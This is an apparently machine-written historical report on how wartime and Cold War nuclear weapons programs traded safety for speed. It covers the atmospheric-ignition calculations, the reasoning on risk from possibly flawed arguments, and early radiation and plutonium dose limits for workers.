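# Safety shortcuts in wartime and Cold War crash nuclear programs

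## What the crash programs were and why they hurried

Between 1942 and 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built nuclear weapons on schedules set by war or rivalry. Historians call such an effort a crash program, one in which a government wants the result as early as possible and gives the work money, staff and priority to match. The best known is the Manhattan Project, which built the American bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952.

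The people who ran these programs worked with materials that can injure people at a distance and stay dangerous for decades, and they often had to choose between meeting a deadline and taking a precaution. In this report, a safety shortcut means skipping, shortening or postponing a known protective step to save time.

### From uranium to plutonium

A fission bomb uses uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is hard to separate. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so the programs made it in reactors. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* explains that uranium-235 atoms release neutrons when they split, and that an atom of uranium-238, the common kind, becomes uranium-239 when it absorbs one. The uranium-239 decays into neptunium-239 and then, within days, into plutonium-239. A reactor whose purpose is to make plutonium is called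 a production reactor. Its heat is unwanted, so operators remove it with water or air.

At Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State, it took about 4,000 pounds of uranium to make one pound of plutonium, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*. The first test device held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, as the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2021) notes in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*. At the Hanford ratio, that core took about 24 tonnes of uranium.

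The next step is reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from the used fuel. Hanford's workers dissolved the fuel rods in a series of chemical baths to extract the tiny amounts of plutonium inside, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. The used fuel also contains fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which are so radioactive that operators must work by remote control behind thick concrete. Most of these fragments end up in high-level waste, a liquid that gives off heat and radiation and needs shielded tanks, and often cooling, for years. The plutonium leaves the plant long before anyone has to decide what to do with this waste, so a manager short of time can put that decision off.

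### Activity and dose

Activity is the rate at which a quantity of material decays. One becquerel is one decay per second, and one curie, the older unit, is 37 billion becquerels, roughly the activity of a gram of radium. Releases from bomb plants run to thousands or millions of curies. For comparison, the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 released about 2.4 million curies of cesium-137, according to *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993).

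Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, measured in grays or rads (1 gray is 100 rad). Some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy, so specialists weight the absorbed dose for biological harm and give the result in sieverts or rems (1 sievert is 100 rem). The wartime records mostly use the roentgen, a unit of exposure to X-rays or gamma rays. One roentgen of gamma rays gives a dose of roughly one rem.

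A chest X-ray gives a patient about a hundredth of a rem. Cochran and colleagues put natural background radiation in many cities at 10 to 20 millionths of a roentgen an hour, which adds up to about 0.1 to 0.2 roentgens a year. A Department of Energy worker today may receive about 5 rem a year. A whole-body dose of 250 to 650 rem would kill half the people who received it. The range is wide because survival depends on how fast the dose arrives and what medical care follows. The same total spread over years does not kill in this way, but it raises the risk of cancer, which may take decades to appear.

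### The deadlines and who set them

The Americans hurried because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that a chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible. *Project Trinity, 1945-1946* (Maag and Rohrer 1996), an official account of the first test, describes the planning that followed. A British committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and that work on it should start at once. That December Roosevelt appointed his own committee, which in June 1942 recommended a fast program that would cost up to $100 million and might produce a weapon by July 1944. The same month, the physicist Arthur Compton warned his superiors that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, German bombs could be falling in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this and was assuming that the Germans were as able as the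 Americans. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the project's scientists and administrators firmly believed for most of the war that they were in a race.

The Allies continued to fear a German bomb long after the evidence for one had weakened. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German effort was making no real progress. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the mission that searched captured laboratories, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, would not rely on either finding until Allied troops held the German scientists and their uranium. His caution can explain the project's pace up to the spring of 1945, but not after that.

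Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, at the end of 1944 because Germany was no longer in the race to build a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, some feared for their careers, and most were content to let others decide how to use their work. His account of their motives deserves some caution, because he was looking back after forty years on a choice that set him apart. But none of the motives he listed depended on Germany, which fits with the program not slowing down after Germany was out of the race. He also recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

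President Harry Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam, outside Berlin, and delayed the meeting until mid-July 1945 in the hope of having a proven bomb by then, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Groves ordered the first test, code-named Trinity, for 16 July so that Truman would know in time whether the bomb worked.

The Soviet effort had been tiny until then, with about twenty physicists by the museum's count. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the order that turned it into a crash program, available in translation as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945). The order put a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of everything from uranium mines to the finished bomb. No outside organization or person could interfere in the work or demand information about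 it without special permission. On its face, that rule kept out health inspectors as well as auditors. According to a Wilson Center history, the committee was directly under Stalin and had practically unlimited authority. The party leadership abolished it in June 1953, a few months after his death.

Stalin also told the scientists how he wanted them to work. He met Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific leader, on 25 January 1946. Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov … and Stalin* (1946) record that they were not to look for cheap ways or to polish, but to do the job "quickly in the crude basic manner". In June the government ordered a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948 (*Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525*, 1946, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Nobody could have met that deadline, because the country's first reactor for producing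 plutonium, which camp prisoners had helped to build in the Urals, did not start until June 1948, five months after it had passed. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on 29 August 1949.

American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test, and Truman (1949) made the news public. Within months, Washington was debating whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which draws much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, two physicists on the government's advisory committee, objected that such a weapon came close to genocide in its practical effect, in a passage that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), dated 31 January, Truman nevertheless directed the Atomic Energy Commission, without naming a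 date, to continue its work on the weapon until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. The Soviet test had already made the work urgent, and the commission's laboratories exploded a first full-scale device in November 1952 and a series of more practical designs in the spring of 1954, beginning with a test called Bravo. Britain, meanwhile, was working to explode a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could prevent it.

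| Program | Date set in advance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first bomb | July 1944 (estimate of 1942); later mid-July 1945, for Potsdam | Trinity test, 16 July 1945 |
| Soviet Union, plutonium bomb | 1 January 1948 (resolution of June 1946) | First production reactor, June 1948; first test, 29 August 1949 |
| United States, hydrogen bomb | No public date; decision of 31 January 1950 | First full-scale device, 1 November 1952; Bravo test, 1 March 1954 |
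| Britain, hydrogen bomb | Ahead of an expected ban on tests | Tests in 1957 |

The American estimate of 1942 was at least a technical guess, but the later dates depended on a conference, a rival's progress or a possible treaty. None of these dates was based on an estimate of how long safe work would take.

### Four ways to buy time

Crash programs save much of their time by spending money on things like extra staff and parallel designs, which need not make the work more dangerous. Los Alamos worked on two bomb designs at once in case one failed. In July 1944 one of them, a gun-type plutonium bomb, proved unworkable, and the laboratory moved its people to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. But money can't make radioactive material decay faster, or reveal sooner an illness that takes ten years to appear. Where money can't save time, a manager in a hurry has four ways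 to save it by reducing safety.

One shortcut is to build before the tests are finished. The same Soviet resolution of June 1946 let the Interior Ministry put up the bomb laboratory without an approved project or a cost estimate. Los Alamos also overlapped its work. On 14 July 1945 a team there fired a full-size copy of the Trinity explosives, without any plutonium, to see whether the design would work. Carr recounts that at roughly the same hour a crew at the test site began hoisting the real device up its tower. The first reading was discouraging, but after some hours with the data the theorist Hans Bethe concluded that the bomb would probably work. If the first reading had been right, the worst outcome would have been a failed test. But when a reactor or a tank of waste is put into use before its trials are done, workers and neighbors bear the risk of whatever the trials would have found.

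Managers can also accept higher exposure. The dose a person receives is the dose rate multiplied by the time spent, so a limit on dose also limits how long someone can stay at a job. In September 1945, parts of the Trinity crater still measured 7 roentgens an hour, and reporters on a press tour could stay for 30 minutes, which capped their exposure at 3.5 roentgens. At that rate, a worker would reach a limit of 5 roentgens in about 43 minutes and a limit of 50 in about seven hours, so under the higher limit one person could do a repair that would otherwise need ten people in turn. In a plant short of trained staff, this saves weeks.

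Crash programs could postpone work that the product did not depend on. Hanford's chemists spent the war refining the separation of plutonium and put off dealing with the chemical waste until the war was over, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford*. In 1946, Soviet planners divided the ten laboratories of their new bomb bureau into two groups. Those for the explosive charge, X-ray measurement, strains and performance were to start between September and December. The laboratory for accident prevention was listed last, in the group due to start between January and June 1947. The bureau could therefore begin its work on explosives before it had anyone whose job was to prevent accidents. The order is only weak evidence of the planners' priorities, since the physics and metallurgy laboratories were also in the later group and the delay was a matter of months.

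The last way is to act on a forecast that has been checked only in part or not at all. About three weeks before Trinity, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that in his opinion nobody outside the area the project controlled would receive a measurable exposure. He had some grounds for this, because in May the test crew had blown up roughly 100 tons of TNT laced with dissolved reactor fuel, and almost all of the radioactive material had gone high into the air. But Trinity was some two hundred times as powerful, and its fireball drew in hundreds of tons of earth, which made heavy radioactive dust. Fallout came down well beyond the site. The planners had kept 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready for an evacuation in case Oppenheimer was wrong, a precaution that a program would skip if it trusted its forecast completely.

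### Shortcuts, unknown hazards and accidents

A decision counts as a shortcut if people knew of a protective step when they made the decision, but skipped or delayed it to save time. Some of the harm in these programs had other causes. The handling of Hanford's waste was a shortcut, since the chemists knew they were producing the waste and postponed treating it because of the war.

An unknown hazard does not meet the first condition. Before July 1945 nobody had seen a nuclear explosion, and Maag and Rohrer point out that the scientists could not be certain of its effects or of the dangers from its blast and radiation. They had to base protection on calculations. They had not skipped measuring a real nuclear cloud, because there had never been one to measure. But if someone can name an experiment that would settle the matter, going ahead without it to meet a date is a shortcut, even if the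 hazard is still unknown.

An ordinary accident happens without anyone having traded safety for time. During the May rehearsal, a stray electrical signal set off the TNT a quarter of a second early and the scientists lost some of their data, an accident that could have happened on any test range in any year.

Hindsight can make it hard to tell which risks were shortcuts. According to Carr, the safety plan for Trinity advised that nobody should willingly take more than 5 roentgens at one exposure, while Maag and Rohrer give the limit as 5 roentgens over two months. Both are looser than the modern limit of about 5 a year. But the modern limit rests partly on decades of medical follow-up that nobody had in 1945, so the difference does not by itself prove a shortcut. Proving one requires knowing what doctors at the time believed was safe and whether anyone overrode them to keep to a date.

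## The question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, a few physicists in the American program asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere through fusion, in which two light nuclei join and release energy. Most of the air is nitrogen. If a bomb heated some of it enough for the nuclei to fuse, the energy they released might heat the nearby air enough to fuse too, and the reaction might spread around the planet. The program was in a hurry, and nobody could test this on a small scale first. The physicists had to settle the question mainly by calculation, although a laboratory could measure one of the quantities on which the answer depended.

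### From Berkeley to Trinity

According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Edward Teller, a physicist who later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, California. The scientists also considered a reaction between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapor. Oppenheimer took the matter seriously enough to travel by train that summer to see Arthur Compton at his lakeside vacation home in Michigan. Compton ran the project's reactor laboratory in Chicago and was the leading expert on how light scatters off electrons, which affects how fast very hot air cools. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled that they saw a need for further experiments to confirm that the air could not undergo a runaway reaction.

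*The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, dates Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan to July 1943 and says he traveled from Los Alamos. The earlier date is more likely, because the worry that prompted the trip arose from the Berkeley meeting.

Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, thought Teller was wrong and had made unjustified assumptions in his calculation. In a 1982 interview, he said he had not believed the idea "from the first minute" and would not have made the trip in Oppenheimer's place. He estimated that the first bomb would reach neither the temperature nor the pressure needed for ignition. But as Wiescher and Langanke point out, nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so the physicists had no experimental grounds for calling ignition impossible.

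At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a theorist known as a good calculator. undefined314, a contributor to an online physics forum, quotes a 1991 interview in which Bethe said that Konopinski's work had settled the question. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that the calculations had shown that energy losses would exceed energy production at any temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that before the Trinity test, which did not ignite the atmosphere, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets from his colleagues on whether the explosion would wipe out all life on earth.

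Konopinski, Teller and a technician, Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). The report is dated 1946, the year after the test. The project's leaders went into the test with Bethe's estimates and whatever Konopinski had worked out by then. Some popular accounts, including the one in Nautilus, leave the mistaken impression that the report came first and cleared the way for the bomb.

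Bethe and Hawkins both described that wartime work after the test, when the outcome was known. Bethe's language grew firmer over the years. After the war, according to Time magazine, he told a Senate committee that atomic bombs seemed "extremely unlikely" to ignite the air or the sea. By the 1970s he was calling it impossible. Physicists had measured the reactions in the meantime, which may explain part of the change, but his later certainty does not show that he was certain in 1942.

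### The calculation in the 1946 report

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated both rates over a wide range of temperatures. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. Where they did not know a quantity, they aimed to overestimate the danger, so that the true margin would be wider than the calculated one.

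To estimate the energy gained, the three physicists looked mainly at the fusion of two nitrogen-14 nuclei. Oxygen is much more stable and yields comparatively little energy. Hydrogen is scarce in air, but they considered it separately because intense heating over the ocean could throw up clouds of steam. Two nitrogen nuclei can form several products when they react. The physicists assumed that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when the products are a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). By comparison, splitting one plutonium nucleus releases about 200 MeV.

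Konopinski and his colleagues also needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Physicists express this as a cross section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen, so the team used 2 barns, roughly the geometric size of the nuclei, which assumes that every collision leads to fusion. But nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so slow ones rarely get close enough to react. The team did the calculation twice, once with 2 barns at every speed and once with a lower figure for slow nuclei.

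If the fusion cross section is 2 barns at every speed, the energy gain per nitrogen nucleus is about 420,000 × √T MeV per second, where T is the temperature expressed as an energy in MeV (1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees). At 10 MeV, the gain is about 1.3 million MeV per second, and a nucleus would last only about seven microseconds before it fused.

The energy loss comes mainly from electrons. In air this hot, electrons have separated from their atoms and emit X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, a process called bremsstrahlung. Cold air is transparent to most of this radiation over the relevant distances, so the energy leaves the burning region without heating the air next to it. Fast fusion fragments transfer energy more readily to particles of similar weight, so fusion energy goes first to the nuclei and reaches the electrons more slowly. The electrons therefore stay cooler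 than the nuclei. The three physicists estimated the electrons' temperature by finding the point at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature, and thousands of times larger at the lower temperatures. But the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which the three physicists found disquieting. That margin is thin for a calculation that relies on an unmeasured cross section. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so a true value of 3.2 barns instead of 2 would have left no margin at that temperature.

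The figure of 1.6 leaves out another energy loss, caused by a form of Compton scattering. In a large ball of hot air, X-rays strike hot electrons on their way out and, on average, gain energy from them. The loss grows with the size of the ball because the X-rays have more hot air to cross. Konopinski and his colleagues estimated that it would quench the reaction within a few hundred meters, which is short compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

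Their conclusion was still guarded. They wrote that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely, but they allowed for a distant chance that some less simple kind of burning might keep itself going. They also noted that a reaction which died out after a few hundred meters might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the earth and the radioactive contamination. They ended by saying that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

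### How much air a bomb would have to heat

The safety factor of 1.6 applies to air at 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature all at once. If the volume were too small, the energetic particles from fusion would escape before sharing their energy. The report put the distance such a particle travels through the hot air at 57 meters, so the heated ball of air would need at least that radius.

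The energy needed to heat this ball can be estimated roughly from the number of nuclei in it. The ball has a volume of about 775,000 cubic meters. At the report's figure of 4 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic centimeter of air, it contains about 3 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, a nucleus has on average one and a half times that much energy, or 15 MeV. Heating the nuclei alone would therefore take about 4.7 × 10³² MeV, equivalent to 18,000 megatons of TNT. The Trinity bomb released about 20 kilotons, so it would have taken some 900,000 such bombs, with all their energy going into the ball.

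Konopinski, Marvin and Teller included the energy of the electrons and calculated that igniting the atmosphere would require the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of material, compared with about 6 kilograms in the Trinity core. They also estimated that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, because the rest would go into radiation. On that basis, a bomb like Trinity fell short of the required energy by a factor of roughly 100 million.

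Hydrogen bombs came closer to supplying the energy needed. The report's summary mentions that bombs with a volume above 1,000 cubic meters, about the size of a small apartment building, might reach the dangerous temperature. A hydrogen bomb puts less of its energy into radiation than a fission bomb does. Konopinski and his colleagues also considered a version of the reaction in which nitrogen turns into carbon and oxygen. These heavier fragments stop sooner, so a ball of air with a radius of 7 meters might be enough. It would contain about 540 times less air, and by the same arithmetic its nuclei would need about 33 megatons. The Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, so the energy requirement alone did not always rule out ignition. It would still be difficult to get that energy into the nuclei at 116 billion degrees, and this version of the reaction releases less energy, which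 leaves a wider margin between gain and loss.

Bethe had already made a public case based on the temperatures bombs actually produce. In March 1946 the Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs against ships, and scientists had written to ask him whether the sea might explode. Bethe (1946) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb contains many times more inert material than active material, which keeps the air or water around it to about a million degrees. The center of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there carbon takes several million years to react with hydrogen, at least a hundred trillion times as long as an explosion takes. A star can keep burning because its radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small volume of hot water would lose its heat very rapidly.

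Bethe also addressed the objection that he was extending theory beyond what anyone had tested. The particles had less energy than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and experiments had always confirmed the theory when it was extended to lower energies. The main danger was a resonance, a particular energy at which two nuclei react far more readily than usual. He wrote that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten short of ignition. He conceded that the comparison with stars was only supplementary evidence, since physicists also knew the temperatures inside stars from theory. His assurance covered "atomic bombs of present construction". He expected future bombs to be safe too, but he called a detailed study before the test of any improved bomb "absolutely essential".

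### Measuring what the report had assumed

By the early 1950s there were improved bombs to study, including hydrogen bombs that would release up to a thousand times as much energy as earlier bombs. The military was also testing bombs under water, which is denser than air and contains far more hydrogen, and scientists considered whether oxygen nuclei in the ocean might fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the fusion of medium-heavy nuclei, including nitrogen with nitrogen and oxygen with oxygen.

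Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements and later the laboratory's director, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him and his colleagues directly why anyone wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke don't suggest that this secrecy spoiled the results, but it removed a possible check. Experimenters who know how their data will be used can say whether the measurements cover the right range of energies, or whether the people using them have misread them.

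The measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Bombs also heat the air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature nearly all nuclei move far too slowly to overcome their repulsion. Laboratory data published in 1976 suggest that the cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn. If so, the 1946 calculation overstated the gain by at least a factor of two, and the lowest safety factor should have been about 3.2 instead of 1.6, before counting Compton scattering.

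So the policy of exaggerating the danger had worked as intended. Compton and Oppenheimer had seen a need for the experiments in 1942, and the report called for them in 1946, but the accelerator needed for them wasn't built until the early 1950s, and the United States kept testing bombs in the meantime.

### Three in a million

The best-known figure on this question is a threshold of three in a million, which comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton told her it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculations had shown a chance of more than about three in a million that the bomb would vaporize the earth. She added that the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work continued.

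There are good reasons to doubt this. *Nautilus* notes that many of the remarks Buck attributed to Compton repeat almost word for word what he had published in *Atomic Quest* three years earlier, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place as she described it. Bethe believed that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. The physics in her article is also imprecise. Buck reports that Compton called hydrogen nuclei unstable, which no physicist of his standing would have said without qualification.

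The number doesn't fit the kind of calculation the physicists made. Konopinski and his colleagues compared a rate of gain with a rate of loss, so their result was a ratio. To turn a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability, someone would have had to judge how likely the assumptions were to be wrong by that much, and the report shows no sign of such a judgment. Compton may have named a threshold in conversation to show how small a risk he would have tolerated. Buck's claim that a calculation came out just under it is much harder to believe.

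Even taken at face value, the threshold is less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations.

In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the threshold by quoting it in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley feared that a bomb might set off a reaction that would consume the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. Bethe replied in the same journal that nobody had ever found such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but thought there were enough good arguments against it without using a false one.

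Dudley accepted some of the criticism and then put new emphasis on hydrogen in the ocean. The journal's editor replied in print that ordinary hydrogen fuses only at temperatures and pressures like those inside the sun. Roger Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, also reassessed the matter for the government. In a letter quoted by Inside Science, he reported that extremely conservative calculations had ruled out self-sustaining fusion in the air or the sea, even for bombs of unrealistically high yield.

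In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), Weaver and Wood worked out what a nuclear detonation would need to travel an unlimited distance through a thin layer of fluid around a planet or star. They analyzed matter much hotter than the radiation passing through it, as the 1946 report assumed, and also matter at about the same temperature as the radiation. The second case bears on the reservation about less simple kinds of burning that the 1946 report left open.

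### How far to trust a calculated risk

Bethe and Batzel were stating what their calculations implied. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask how much confidence a calculation like that deserves. They were writing about particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the earth. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster, they argue, has really calculated the chance of a disaster if the argument is sound. If X stands for the disaster, A for the argument being sound and ¬A for the argument being flawed, the full probability is:

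P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The expert's report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The rest of the formula covers the case where the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader finds the argument solid but allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. This possibility contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. That part of the risk would remain even if the report had called disaster impossible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies this reasoning to courts, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰,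 though no one can be that sure of having made no error.

Serious flaws in scientific papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction catches only the worst errors, and physics may have a lower rate. Mistakes can enter through the background theory, the model of the particular case or the arithmetic. As an example of model failure, they cite the 1954 Bravo test. Los Alamos badly underestimated its yield, even though the designers understood the theory and knew the stakes were high.

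One objection is that a flaw in the report might mean the true risk is lower than its figure. Ord and colleagues reply that when the figure is already close to zero, nearly every correction will raise it. Another objection is that their reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. Fusion in air did have a plausible mechanism, which is why it needed an analysis.

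Under the formula, a threshold of three in a million would have allowed at most a three-in-a-thousand chance that the physicists' argument was flawed, if they thought a flawed argument still left only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition. That is a demanding standard for a calculation that a small group made in secret, without measured cross sections.

But the size of the physical margin matters too. Ord and colleagues count a model as adequate if it is accurate enough for the question, even when it is not strictly correct. Even if the estimate of the energy needed to heat the air had been wrong by a factor of ten, the Trinity bomb would still have been millions of times too weak. Only a very large error or an unforeseen effect could have overturned the conclusion. For a bomb of that size, a flaw that changed the conclusion was therefore much less likely than a flaw of any kind. At 10 MeV,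 where the margin was 1.6, an ordinary mistake could have been enough to change it.

Independent arguments also reduce the risk of error. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The physicists had several arguments against ignition. Radiation carried energy away faster than fusion could supply it, a bomb could not heat enough air, and the real temperatures were lower than those inside stars, which do not explode. These arguments were not fully independent, because the same people developed them using much of the same nuclear theory. But a wrong guess about the nitrogen cross section would have weakened the first argument far more than the others.

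The test showed that a bomb of that kind does not ignite the air, but it is little evidence of how carefully the physicists had judged the risk beforehand. Ord and colleagues describe a similar problem, which Tegmark and Bostrom had noticed in 2005, in the accelerator debate. People can only observe a world in which the catastrophe has not happened, so the survival of the earth is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. For the same reason, the decision in 1945 has to be judged by what the physicists knew before the test.

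### Whether the physicists took a shortcut

Measuring the nitrogen cross section was a known safety precaution. Compton and Oppenheimer saw the need for experiments in 1942, but nobody had done them by July 1945, when Groves wanted the test finished in time for the Potsdam Conference. Omitting them looks like a shortcut in the most literal sense.

The failure to measure the cross section before the test may not have been a safety shortcut. The measurement could hardly have changed the answer for the first bomb, because 2 barns was already a high guess and the bomb was far too small to heat the necessary volume of air. There is also no evidence that anyone proposed the measurement before the test and was overruled because of the schedule. Oak Ridge needed a purpose-built accelerator to do it several years later. The people in charge more likely thought Bethe and Konopinski had answered the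 question, and they were right about the physics.

The case that the physicists took a shortcut is stronger for how the work was checked. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat a risk calculation independently, and that one team try to prove the danger while another tries to assess it objectively. The wartime physicists did something like this by accident, since Teller argued for the danger and Bethe argued against it. But Teller and two others then wrote the report that dismissed it, secrecy kept outsiders from examining the argument, and the full written version appeared only after the test. Writing it out in 1944 or early 1945 and giving it to a few physicists who had not worked on it would have taken very little time compared with building the bomb. Skipping that step was a small shortcut, although secrecy was probably as much the reason as the deadline.

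The program had less excuse with hydrogen bombs, because its own scientists had already written down their doubts. Bethe had called for a new study before any improved bomb, and the 1946 report had identified much larger weapons as the ones that might reach the dangerous temperatures. This time the government did pay for the missing experiments, in the same years it was developing those weapons.

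## Radiation limits and accidents among Manhattan Project workers

The Manhattan Project's doctors knew from the start that radiation could kill. X-rays had injured radiologists, and workers who painted watch dials with radium paint had died of the radium in their bones. But the doctors didn't know how much radiation a person could safely take every working day for years, and they knew almost nothing about what plutonium did in the body. They had to set limits anyway, because thousands of people were about to start work.

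### The tolerance dose

The project used the existing American limit for X-rays and gamma rays, 0.1 roentgen a day. Specialists called this a tolerance dose, an exposure a worker could take without visible injury. Dose limits had been in place for nearly a decade before work began at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, according to ORNL's *75 years of science and technology*.

The exposure limit was in line with an earlier proposal that workers should get no more in a month than a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. It was based on the judgment that people exposed at about that level seemed unharmed, not on measurements of biological changes. This reasoning was weak because someone who will develop cancer in fifteen years looks as healthy as anyone else.

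At 0.1 roentgen a day, a worker could receive about 30 roentgens a year, roughly six times the modern limit. NCRP's *Permissible Dose from External Sources* records that a committee of American specialists decided in June 1948 to cut the limit by about half, to 0.3 roentgen a week. According to *Maximum Permissible Dose*, the project's own experiments had essentially upheld the prewar figure. The limit was too high by later standards, but the whole profession had made the same mistake before the war, when there was no deadline.

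The tolerance dose also helps explain the two versions of the Trinity safety limit. Five roentgens over two months is 0.1 roentgen for each of about fifty working days. The other version allowed the same 5 roentgens in a single exposure, so a person could receive fifty days' allowance in an hour. This was much more convenient for a test crew but less cautious than the rule it came from.

### A plutonium limit borrowed from radium

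Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which can't get through skin, so the danger comes from plutonium inside the body. The project's doctors therefore needed a limit on body burden, the amount lodged in a person. Moss and Eckhardt's *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments* (Los Alamos, 1995) traces the first such limit to two memos from January 1944. Glenn Seaborg, whose team in Chicago was working out how to separate plutonium, wrote that he was "seriously worried" about his staff, who would soon be handling relatively large amounts of it, and asked for animal studies to begin at once.

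On 19 January the project's leaders met in Tennessee and settled on a plutonium limit of 5 micrograms. They based it on the limit for radium, which American specialists had set at 0.1 microgram in 1941. People had died with as little as 1.2 micrograms of radium in their bodies, so that limit included a safety margin of about ten. A microgram of plutonium is only about a seventeenth as radioactive as a microgram of radium. Radium also decays into other elements that emit alpha particles, which multiplies the difference by about three. Plutonium therefore seemed about fifty times less dangerous by weight, so its limit was set fifty times higher.

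The comparison assumed that the same alpha energy would do the same harm whichever metal it came from. No animal data existed to check this. Joseph Hamilton, who was to run the experiments at Berkeley, could apparently have received a few micrograms of plutonium earlier, but he preferred to wait for milligrams to get more accurate results. He got 11 milligrams in February 1944, about 2 percent of what the Tennessee reactor had produced by then, and began giving rats 15 micrograms each.

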